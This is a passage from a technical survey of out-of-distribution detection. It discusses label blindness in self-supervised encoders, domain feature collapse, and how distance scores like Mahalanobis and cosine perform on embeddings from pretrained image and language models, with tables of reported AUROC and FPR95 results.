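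In a detection task where three of the expressions are ID classes and surprise is held out as OOD, a surprised photograph of a person gets the same embedding as a happy photograph of that person. OOD scores therefore have the same distribution for ID and OOD photographs, so AUROC is 0.5 for any distance metric. Using labels in scoring doesn't help either, because the three ID expressions have the same mean embedding.

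Choosing different ID classes doesn't help. According to a second result in the paper, filtering the data by one of two independent variables leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Removing every photograph of a surprised face leaves the same four people in the same proportions, so the encoder learns the same thing. This requires expression and identity to be independent. If all the surprised faces belonged to a fifth person, an encoder that recognizes people could help distinguish those photographs from the rest.

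### When the independence is only approximate

Classes and training tasks are rarely fully independent in practice. To cover approximate label blindness, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard lower bound on the error rate e of any attempt to predict a label y with K possible values from an embedding:

$$H_b(e)+e\log_2(K-1)\;\ge\;H(y)-I(z;y),$$

where $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With four equally common expressions and no mutual information, the error is at least 75%, the same as guessing. With 0.1 bits it is at least 58%, and with 1 bit at least 19%.

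These numbers are for naming the expression. Detection is easier because it only requires deciding whether an input is ID or OOD. If half of the test inputs are OOD, that decision has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an embedding with 0.1 bits of information about it could allow an error rate as low as 32%. The strict result is therefore much stronger than the approximate one, since a small amount of mutual information doesn't rule out a moderately useful detector.

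Yang and colleagues conclude that no detector trained without labels can work for every possible set of classes. This follows if the encoder discards any information, since someone could define classes by that information. But a user only needs a detector to work for one set of classes, usually ones that people can tell apart by looking at the images, and an encoder trained without labels may well capture those differences.

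They also argue that every real system risks meeting OOD inputs that overlap with its ID data, because a finite random sample can always miss a class. Their theorem is too strong, because a sample that happens to include every class has no such risk. Their practical argument is better, since a dataset of diseases collected today can't include diseases that appear later.

### The adjacent OOD test

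Yang and colleagues test for blindness on adjacent OOD data, with three random choices of the held-out classes. Apart from the faces and cars described earlier, they use Food-101, which has 101 kinds of dishes. All networks trained from scratch are ResNet-50s on images of 64 by 64 pixels. AUROC was:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier, maximum softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
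| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis with one centre | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |

Some detectors use a diffusion model to fill in masked parts of an image, then measure how much the result differs from the original. These detectors scored between 0.516 and 0.553 on the first three datasets.

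The encoders had learned some useful features. With faces, cars or food as ID data and CIFAR photographs as OOD data, SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of at least 0.981. Its features distinguished faces from trucks but not angry faces from sad ones. Heatmaps showed that the eyebrows and mouth had little influence on the embedding.

On the two CIFAR datasets, SimCLR lagged behind the supervised classifier by 8 to 10 points, roughly half the gap on the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to classes that look more different from one another. Features that distinguish a ship from a frog also help an encoder tell individual photographs apart, so the training task and the classes are far from independent. The CIFAR-10 result varies a lot depending on which classes are held out, with a standard deviation of 8 points over the three splits.

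The supervised classifier was better on every dataset, but its FPR95 on faces, cars and food was still between 81% and 89%, so the task remains mostly unsolved even with labels.

### Labels that come in through captions

Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a version of CLIP that can reject an image as matching none of a list of class names. CLIPN had no training on the ID images. They computed three scores from its outputs:

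| CLIPN score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| Competing-to-win | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Agreeing-to-differ | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

With its best score, CLIPN beat the supervised classifier by 12 points on cars and 6 on food, but lost by 12 on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in the pretraining data, which often name the make and model of a car or the dish on a plate. But captions with the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a human face, such as one of a clenched fist.

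The explanation is plausible, though its evidence is a handful of example images rather than a count. It also means that CLIPN isn't label-free the way SimCLR is, because captions give it something close to class labels during pretraining and it needs the names of the ID classes to compute a score. The faces result shows that the help from captions depends on their words matching what the classes mean.

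### Do encoders really discard the classes?

The theorem requires an encoder that stores the minimum information, but nothing in SimCLR's loss explicitly penalizes storing extra. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work arguing that deep networks compress their inputs even without such a penalty. Some compression certainly happens, but the theorem requires the encoder to discard all extra information.

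SimCLR's training task may also not be independent of the classes. Two photographs of one person differ in expression, so expression helps SimCLR tell them apart. SimCLR can do without expression only if other features already identify each photograph, for example because most people appear once. Whether the encoder fails to represent expression therefore depends on the rest of the dataset and on how many photographs the loss compares at a time, as well as on whether the encoder had labels.

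The test results suggest partial loss. An AUROC of 0.644 on food or 0.776 on CIFAR-10 would be impossible if the embedding contained no information about the classes. On faces and cars, the scores are close enough to 0.5 to be consistent with strict blindness, but they don't prove it. The embedding might encode the expression in a few directions that have little effect on a distance computed over all directions. Training a linear classifier to predict the expression from the frozen embeddings would distinguish the two explanations.

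Another problem with the comparison is that both the encoder and the score change, since the supervised baseline uses class probabilities and SimCLR uses distances. Yang and colleagues also used labels to choose SimCLR's weights, keeping the version whose embeddings gave the best nearest-neighbour classification on validation data. That should have favoured SimCLR, which makes its low scores more convincing.

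A follow-up by an overlapping group fills in the missing combination. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, held out a third of the classes in datasets such as colon tissue, satellite images and playing cards, with five splits each. They scored the same encoders with several detectors and also tested on unrelated datasets. DINOv2's pretraining used no labels. Average AUROC over ten datasets was:

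| Encoder | Score | Held-out classes | Unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | nearest neighbours | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with labels | nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.759 | 0.934 |
| | maximum softmax probability | 0.751 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with labels | nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| | maximum softmax probability | 0.783 | 0.874 |
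| ResNet-50, SupCon | nearest neighbours | 0.780 | 0.878 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.789 | 0.876 |

For held-out classes, once the encoder had trained on labels, the choice of score changed the results by at most about two points within each encoder. The different scores are therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 17 to 19 points in the earlier test, most of which probably comes from the encoder.

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they share the same architecture, starting weights and distance. Fine-tuning with labels raised AUROC on held-out classes by 11 points. Some of that gain could come from training on the ID images rather than from the labels, since the frozen model was not trained on those images. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the same images without labels would separate the two effects.

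The benefit of labels also varied between datasets. For colon tissue, FPR95 on held-out classes was 67.4% with a nearest-neighbour score on frozen DINOv2 features, and 40.0% with the same score on features from a ResNet-50 trained with labels. For kidney tissue the figures were 89.3% and 92.6%, so labels gave no advantage. FPR95 here follows the OpenOOD convention, which treats OOD inputs as the positives.

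### What labels can remove

The last column of the table shows that the same fine-tuning that improved detection of held-out classes lowered AUROC on unrelated datasets from 0.996 to 0.910. *Domain Feature Collapse* explains this with a counterpart to the label blindness theorem. If all the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays, then the features that identify an X-ray are the same for every class and don't help predict the diagnosis. A minimal encoder trained to predict the diagnosis discards them, so it may fail to distinguish a handwritten digit from an X-ray.

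The argument has the same weak point as the original, and the paper acknowledges that full compression may not occur in practice and that poor detection doesn't prove the information is missing. In its colon tissue results, for example, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an FPR95 on unrelated datasets of 53.0% with the maximum softmax probability but 12.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Both scores use the same network, so much of the failure came from the softmax score rather than the encoder. Frozen DINOv2 reached 0.0%, so the fine-tuned encoder could be responsible for the smaller loss that remains.

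*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes the same effect geometrically, calls it domain-sensitivity collapse, and treats neural collapse as its extreme form. Under full collapse, embeddings vary in only C − 1 directions, so a change of domain along any other direction has no effect on the embedding. The effect should be weaker for varied datasets such as ImageNet, because features that identify a domain also help to separate their classes. This may be why the problem rarely shows up on standard benchmarks, which mostly use varied ID data.

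Labels therefore don't guarantee good features for detection, and *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) extends this criticism to supervised detectors in general. In both information-theoretic results, an encoder can drop whatever its training task doesn't need. This can include the features that separate the classes if the encoder is trained without labels, and any other features if it is trained with them.

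One remedy is to use two encoders. *Domain Feature Collapse* first checks each input with nearest neighbours in the frozen DINOv2 embedding, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. Inputs that pass go to a second detector, which uses the encoder trained on labels. With a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours in the second step, AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.992 on unrelated datasets but hardly changed on held-out classes (0.761 to 0.758).

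The filter depends on clean training data. In a dataset of rocks, unusual images such as a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that many unrelated images passed, and FPR95 on unrelated datasets was 52.5%. Lowering the share of accepted training images from 99% to 98% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

### A counterexample on near-OOD data

Du and colleagues predict that labels matter most for near OOD, and encoders trained from scratch without labels did perform poorly on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. But Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report an AUROC of 0.943 on this pair without class labels. They trained a small diffusion model on frozen DINOv3 embeddings of the ID images and used it to score how typical a new embedding is. The relative Mahalanobis distance on a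 network trained with labels had reached 0.810.

This doesn't contradict the graph theorem, which compares training with and without labels on the same images and with the same loss. It does show that whether two datasets are "near" can vary with the encoder. In the theorem, nearness depends on how strongly the OOD images connect to the ID images, and an encoder pretrained on a vast collection can separate images that a small encoder trained only on CIFAR-100 would confuse.

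This result also doesn't refute label blindness, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain everyday animals, vehicles and objects, which a general collection of photographs is likely to cover well. The frozen DINOv2 model did much worse on the held-out classes of specialized datasets, where its AUROC averaged 0.651. The two studies use different versions of the model and different scores, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that pretraining can replace labels only where the encoder has already learned the differences that define the classes.

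## Features from large pretrained vision and language models

Many detectors now take their embeddings from a large model already trained on text or images from the web. Such a detector may use no labels for the in-distribution (ID) data and still benefit from supervision in the model's earlier training on other data. An ImageNet classifier learns from human labels, CLIP from captions, and a language model from text that often discusses the classes a user cares about. Encoders of the DINO family learn from images alone, which comes closest to training without labels, but DINOv2's training set includes images selected for their resemblance to ImageNet and other labelled collections.

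In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) tested an encoder trained with labels from another task. They compared two versions of SimCSE, a contrastive sentence encoder. One was trained on plain sentences, the other on sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one implies or contradicts the other. Neither was trained on the ID data. The average FPR95 was 28.6% for the first and 17.8% for the second. The gain may not come from the labels alone, because one of the OOD datasets, SNLI, is a collection of such labelled pairs, and the second version had probably been trained on some of it.

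### Fine-tuning a language model on the task

The usual way to build a text detector is to fine-tune a pretrained model, which means continuing its training on the labelled ID data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They added a contrastive loss to cross-entropy and compared SupCon with a margin-based loss of their own. For an input i, with P(i) the other members of its class in the batch and N(i) the members of other classes, the margin-based loss is proportional to

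$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\bigl(0,\ \xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\bigr).$$

The first term pulls inputs from the same class together, and the second pushes inputs from different classes apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ, the largest squared distance between two members of one class in the batch. If ξ is 4, two inputs from different classes add 1 to the second sum when their squared distance is 3, and nothing when it is 5.

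Zhou and colleagues used four ID datasets in turn: film reviews from SST-2 and from IMDB, questions from TREC-10, and posts from 20 Newsgroups. Texts from other tasks served as OOD data. The Mahalanobis score used class means and a shared covariance, and the cosine score used the most similar ID validation text. Average FPR95 was:

| Training loss | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax probability |
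|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.3% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| With SupCon | 10.5% | 13.0% | 46.3% |
| With the margin-based loss | 1.7% | 3.8% | 33.7% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, SupCon improved detection slightly on TREC-10 and worsened it on the other three datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to SupCon hardly pushing classes further apart once they are reasonably well separated. Its use of cosine similarity doesn't seem to be the problem, because a version of the margin-based loss that used cosine distance still reached 3.0%.

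SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%, accounts for about four fifths of the drop from 7.3% to 1.7%. On 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%. The size of the gain also varies between studies. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, Zhou and colleagues report a drop from 9.3% to 2.0%. Chen and colleagues used the same model with slightly different OOD data and got a drop from 17.4% to 12.5%, with a worse result on 20 Newsgroups.

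All these OOD texts come from other datasets. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, no combination of loss and score reached an AUROC of 0.80. On 20 Newsgroups, the margin-based loss raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance only from 0.772 to 0.785.

### Skipping the fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, left RoBERTa-base as it was and computed distances on its frozen embeddings. They used a nearest-neighbour distance on normalized embeddings, which needs no labels, and a Mahalanobis distance to class means. They also distinguished three kinds of shift. The OOD texts could come from another source and task, from another source with the same classes, or from held-out classes of the same source. AUROC for one example of each was:

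| ID and OOD data | Score | Frozen | Fine-tuned with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups vs RTE (another source and task) | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| IMDB vs SST-2 (another source, same classes) | Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News topics vs held-out news topics | Nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 0.924 |
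| | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.887 |

The fine-tuned figures for news come from the paper's epoch-by-epoch results, because its main table repeats the SupCon figures in the cross-entropy row.

The frozen model groups texts by source much more than by class. The average angle between the class centres of 20 Newsgroups was 1.5 degrees, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own class. All the posts therefore form one compact cluster, and text from other sources falls outside it. Held-out news topics fall inside the cluster of the other news topics, so the frozen model detects them poorly. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class centres of 20 Newsgroups were 91 degrees apart on average, and a typical post was 20 degrees from its centre.

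More fine-tuning had opposite effects on the two kinds of test. For IMDB against SST-2, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.996 to 0.951 after one epoch and 0.893 after ten. On the held-out news topics, it rose from 0.550 to 0.829 after one epoch and 0.887 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early when both classification and detecting out-of-distribution text matter. Training only a linear classifier on top of the frozen model is not a good alternative, since on 20 Newsgroups it reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

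IMDB and SST-2 both contain positive and negative film reviews, so under the usual class-based definition, neither is OOD for the other. Zhou and colleagues excluded the pair for this reason. A detector with a near-perfect score on this pair would reject reviews that the classifier might handle well.

Another option is to use the frozen and fine-tuned models together. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compute

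$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)},$$

where p(x) is the probability a language model gives to the whole text. The score needs no class labels. Suppose a newsgroup post has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ before fine-tuning on newsgroup posts and 10⁻³⁸ after. Its score is 0.01. A short film review with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under both models scores 1 and looks OOD, even though it is far more probable than the post.

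When Llama 2 7B was used to separate SST-2 (out-of-distribution) from 20 Newsgroups (in-distribution), the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, while the likelihood alone had 0.008. The likelihood probably failed because every additional word lowers the probability of a text, which makes short sentences look typical. The ratio cancels most of this effect.

### Why language-model vectors crowd into a narrow cone

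In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different texts in CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. It was 0.9991 in RoBERTa-large, so two unrelated requests are only about 2.4 degrees apart. In LLaMA-7B it was 0.47, or about 62 degrees.

Liu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2019), who attribute this crowding to the training loss. To predict a word, a language model scores every word in the vocabulary by comparing its vector with the vector of the context. Training raises the score of the correct word and lowers the scores of all others. A rare word is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing its vector away from the context vectors in roughly the same direction, and the many rare words end up crowded on one side. The loss is then lower when context vectors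 point away from that side, so training gives them a large component in common. This doesn't explain why LLaMA's vectors are less crowded than RoBERTa's. The two models differ in size, training data and training task, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of these factors.

To see what crowding does to a distance, write each embedding as a shared part m plus an individual part $e_i$ that is perpendicular to m. If the individual parts point in unrelated directions, the average cosine is about

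$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

When the average cosine is 0.9991, the individual part is about 3% as long as the shared part, and when it is 0.47, the two are about equally long.

The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, so the shared part cancels. Cosine similarity keeps it, but when the shared part is large,

$$1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\approx\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2}{2\lVert m\rVert^2}.$$

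The cosines all lie in a tiny range, but they still rank pairs of embeddings by the Euclidean distance between their individual parts. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so crowding alone shouldn't ruin a cosine detector. The near-perfect nearest-neighbour results on frozen RoBERTa-base support this, since that detector uses normalized embeddings from a very crowded space.

A more likely problem is that a few directions with large variance dominate the individual parts, and only the Mahalanobis distance corrects for that. Barkley and colleagues list results on CLINC150 for frozen BERT, an earlier model of the same type as RoBERTa. The Euclidean distance to class means, which a shared offset does not affect, had an AUROC of only 0.553, while the Mahalanobis distance to the same means had 0.767.

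### Cosine and Mahalanobis scores on larger language models

Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is the best detector for large language models and attribute this to their less crowded embeddings. Their results support this only in part. They held out half of the banking requests in CLINC150 as OOD data and used the embedding of the last token (a word or piece of a word) in each request:

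| Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 |
| LLaMA-65B, frozen | 0.951 | 0.956 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.821 | 0.793 |

The two scores differ by less than a point of AUROC on every LLaMA model in the table. RoBERTa did much worse than LLaMA with both scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, which the shared component does not affect. Crowding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the models.

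Cosine similarity had a clear advantage over the Mahalanobis distance when labelled data were scarce. With one banking example per class for both fine-tuning and scoring, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.905, while the Mahalanobis distance had exactly 0.5. This is because each example equals its class mean, so all deviations from the means are zero and there is no covariance to estimate. With five examples per class, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.962 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.863.

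The fine-tuning method also affected detection. Liu and colleagues compared training LLaMA to generate the class name as text with adding an ordinary classification layer. Generating the class name led to less overfitting and better detection, especially with distance scores.

Model size helped most on near-OOD data. All the frozen LLaMA models detected text from other datasets almost perfectly, but only the 65B model passed 0.95 on held-out banking requests. Barkley and colleagues found a similar trend with a single-centre Mahalanobis distance, which uses no labels. On CLINC150 requests that the assistant doesn't support, AUROC was 0.791 for BERT, 0.856 for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 0.903 for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. But with SST-2 as ID data and other datasets as OOD data, BERT scored 0.965 and the largest Qwen3 model 0.951.

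### Choosing a layer and a pooling method

A language model produces one vector per token in every layer, and the detector has to reduce these to a single embedding. The standard choice for BERT and RoBERTa is the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. Fine-tuning adapts that vector to the classification task, which may remove information the detector could use.

Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and a Mahalanobis distance, this lowered average FPR95 from 17.4% to 3.1% without changing the training. Averaging only over tokens gave 14.8%, and averaging only over layers gave 13.3%.

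The improvement depended heavily on the kind of shift:

| ID and OOD data | Standard embedding | Average over tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 vs IMDB (another source) | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| SST-2 vs customer reviews (another source) | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| News topics vs held-out news topics | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| CLINC150 vs unsupported requests | 0.976 | 0.979 |

The averaged embedding contains more information about style and form than the standard one. A classifier trained to predict sentence length was right 49% of the time with the standard embedding and 91% with the averaged one. SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB of full reviews, so the detector may have separated them largely by length.

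For held-out classes, there is no reliable rule for choosing between one layer's score and the combined scores of all layers. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, using a fine-tuned BERT-base and holding out half of the classes in Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions. Combining layers raised the AUROC of the cosine score from 0.886 to 0.906 but lowered that of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.886 to 0.872.

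LaCL uses a supervised contrastive loss to train a model's layers to contribute different information to a single embedding. It raised the AUROC of the cosine score from 0.921 to 0.949 when half of the CLINC150 classes were held out. Gains on this harder kind of test therefore seem to require changing the training as well as the pooling.

### Image encoders trained with and without text

DINO encoders learn by matching the outputs of two networks that receive different crops of the same image. One network is a slowly updated copy of the other. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on the third version, reports ImageNet accuracy within a point of the best image-text encoders, although models trained with labels or captions used to do better at classification.

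Barkley and colleagues computed a single-centre Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv3 embeddings, with no class labels in training or scoring. SSB-hard and NINCO are the near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-200. AUROC by size of the encoder was:

| ID and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
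| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Near-OOD detection improved greatly with encoder size, while far-OOD detection on SVHN got slightly worse. DINOv3, which is trained without labels, had a near-OOD average of 0.797 at the base size and 0.887 at the large size. Genç and colleagues' ResNet-18, a small network trained with labels on ImageNet-200, averaged 0.835 using class probabilities, so DINOv3 surpassed it only at the largest size.

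The choice of score also mattered less for larger encoders. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the Mahalanobis distance and Barkley and colleagues' diffusion-based score shrank from 9.3 points with the small encoder to 3.7 with the base and 0.5 with the large. They compared only these two scores, so other distances might still differ.

With an image-text encoder, maximum concept matching compares an image's embedding with the text embeddings of the ID class names and uses the highest softmax probability as the score. It needs no ID images, but the class names serve as labels in scoring. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for this score on CLIP and for nearest neighbours on DINOv2, with ImageNet as ID data. Average FPR95 was 42.7% for CLIP and 28.3% for DINOv2, while AUROC was closer, at 0.908 and 0.922.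 CLIP did better on one of the four OOD datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the CLIP detector used class names and the DINOv2 detector used unlabelled ID images.

A fairer comparison uses the same distances on every encoder, but it also needs tests hard enough to show differences between them. In one set of results in *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), DINOv2, two CLIP models and several supervised transformers all had an AUROC of at least 0.998 with nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis++ and the relative Mahalanobis distance. With maximum softmax probability, the AUROC ranged from 0.907 to 0.969. The distances clearly beat class probabilities in these results, but their scores are too close to perfect to rank the encoders or the distances.

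Features learned from image-text training can also lack the relevant detail. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) tested frozen encoders on defects in manufactured objects, using one normal image of each object as the reference. DINOv3 located defects best, and CLIP did far worse. Captions rarely mention a scratch or a bent pin, so training on them does little to make CLIP represent such defects. CLIPN's mixed results on held-out classes are consistent with this explanation.

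*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on two collections of images and captions and found that the choice of collection affected OOD detection more than the collection's size did. Further training on ImageNet-12K, a labelled set with far more classes than the standard ImageNet, also improved detection, but some other fine-tuned versions did worse than the original CLIP.

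### ReMaD on image-text encoders

*ReMaD* compares distances on the image embeddings of three frozen encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2. It uses ID labels only in scoring, to compute class means and a shared covariance. The method itself is the Mahalanobis distance without its lowest-variance directions. Average AUROC over the three encoders, on near-OOD and far-OOD data, was:

| ID data | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | ReMaD |
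|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.620, 0.644 | 0.695, 0.819 | 0.718, 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.806, 0.890 | 0.922, 0.995 | 0.928, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.732, 0.765 | 0.856, 0.978 | 0.863, 0.979 |
| MIDOG (tumour tissue) | 0.702, 0.774 | 0.856, 0.998 | 0.862, 0.999 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the covariance at all. Averaged over the whole table, AUROC was 0.742 for the Euclidean distance, 0.890 for Mahalanobis and 0.903 for ReMaD. Dropping directions added about four points on ImageNet and less than half a point on the other datasets.

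In the *MahaVar* experiments on supervised ImageNet classifiers, the covariance made almost no difference once the embeddings were normalized. It may matter much more here because CLIP was not trained on the user's classes, so its embeddings vary in many ways unrelated to them, and the covariance reduces the weight of that variation. Differences in embedding length may also hurt the Euclidean baseline. ReMaD's comparison lacks the cosine and Mahalanobis++ baselines that would help separate these explanations.

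MIDOG was chosen as a task outside what the encoders had learned. Its three ID classes are dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue from breast tumours. Matching images to the class names gave accuracies of 22% to 31%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Assigning images to the nearest class mean gave 81% to 84%. The encoders' visual features were useful for these images even though the class names were not, so a detector that relies on names would have missed most of the useful information in those features.

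The near-OOD images for MIDOG come from other domains of the same collection, so a detector can succeed by recognizing a different kind of tissue. This is easier than detecting a new cell type within the same tissue, and it may explain why the MIDOG results look better than those of frozen DINOv2 on held-out classes of specialized datasets, where AUROC averaged 0.651.

### When pretraining has already covered the OOD classes

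OOD classes are absent from the user's ID data but may be common in a pretrained encoder's training data. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that benchmarks built from everyday objects almost inevitably overlap with CLIP's pretraining data. It warns that some methods may therefore identify OOD images by recognizing their classes rather than by inferring that they are unfamiliar.

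Removing copies of the test images doesn't solve this. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) discusses earlier work that found exact or near duplicates of many test images in CLIP's training data. CLIP still classified well after researchers corrected for them. The paper argues that CLIP's success on drawings and other renditions came from the many other renditions in its training data. This evidence concerns classification, but detection has the same problem, because an encoder trained on thousands of leopard images has learned the class even if the test images weren't among them.

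Overlap with the OOD data can raise or lower a detection score, depending on where it occurs. In the document benchmark that *Decodable but Not Detectable* corrected, the supposedly OOD class, memos, was in both the fine-tuning data and the reference set. The AUROC was 0.555 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.634 for nearest neighbours. Removing memos and retraining raised these scores to 0.937 and 0.924. Even before the correction, a linear rule fitted with OOD labels separated the memos perfectly. The distances failed because the reference set contained memos, so new memos were close to it.

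Overlap between the pretraining data and the out-of-distribution test classes affects the encoder but not the reference set. For example, the encoder may have learned during pretraining to separate leopards from cats, while the detector's reference set contains only cats. The detector then performs well on leopards because the pretrained features place them far from the reference set.

Such a detector can still be useful. A company that wants its pet classifier to reject photographs of cars benefits from an encoder pretrained on images of cars, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues deliberately use pretraining as prior knowledge about OOD text. But a high AUROC on everyday objects is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new disease or a product introduced after pretraining. Researchers could test this directly by pretraining two encoders on the same data, but removing every image and caption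 of a chosen class for one of them, and comparing how well the same distance metric detects that class with each encoder.

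## Choosing a distance without examples of what is out of distribution

Researchers compare distances on OOD test data, but someone building a real detector has to choose the encoder, layer, distance and any constants before seeing an OOD input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no choice based on ID data alone can be reliable (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of *Position*).

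### The "wrong questions" objection

A distance shows whether an input's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input belongs to an unknown class. Li and colleagues describe two ways the answers to these questions can differ.

An encoder may give ID and OOD inputs the same features. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Label blindness is the corresponding problem for encoders trained without labels.

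To look for this problem in larger models, they trained a linear classifier to separate embeddings of ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from the same datasets. They call any shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, because the classifier was trained on OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. With ImageNet as ID data and photographs of other kinds of objects as OOD data, the shortfall was still over 5 points for the largest DINOv2 model.

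The useful differences between ID and OOD embeddings may also lie in a few directions that the ID data don't reveal. Li and colleagues found the directions in which ID and OOD embeddings together vary most, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256. Picking the best of these four numbers raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. But for a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which discounts directions using ID data alone, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

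### How much of the gap could a detector close?

A distance score can outperform the linear classifier. If OOD embeddings surround the ID data, no linear boundary separates the two groups, but distance from the centre of the ID data does. "Irreducible" is therefore too strong, although a linear rule fitted to many OOD examples is usually hard to beat.

Part of the linear classifier's advantage also comes from being fitted on the same OOD dataset it is tested on. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang found that a linear rule on the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.989 on new images from the OOD dataset it was fitted on, but 0.917 on a dataset left out of the fitting. A distance-based score with no fitted constants reached 0.891, so the linear rule's lead fell from almost 10 points to 2.5 when the OOD dataset was new. This supports the claim that the best rule depends on the OOD data, but it also makes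 the linear classifier's score an unrealistic target for detectors.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* replies to the position paper and largely agrees with it. It compares a linear rule fitted with OOD labels to the best of three detectors fitted without them. The gap between them was 0.001 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, between 0.05 and 0.10 on four held-out classes of documents, and 0.29 on a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware. So the objection matters a great deal for some OOD data and hardly at all for others. The paper also retracts an earlier finding that the gap grows as OOD data get nearer, because the measure of nearness was itself a detection score.

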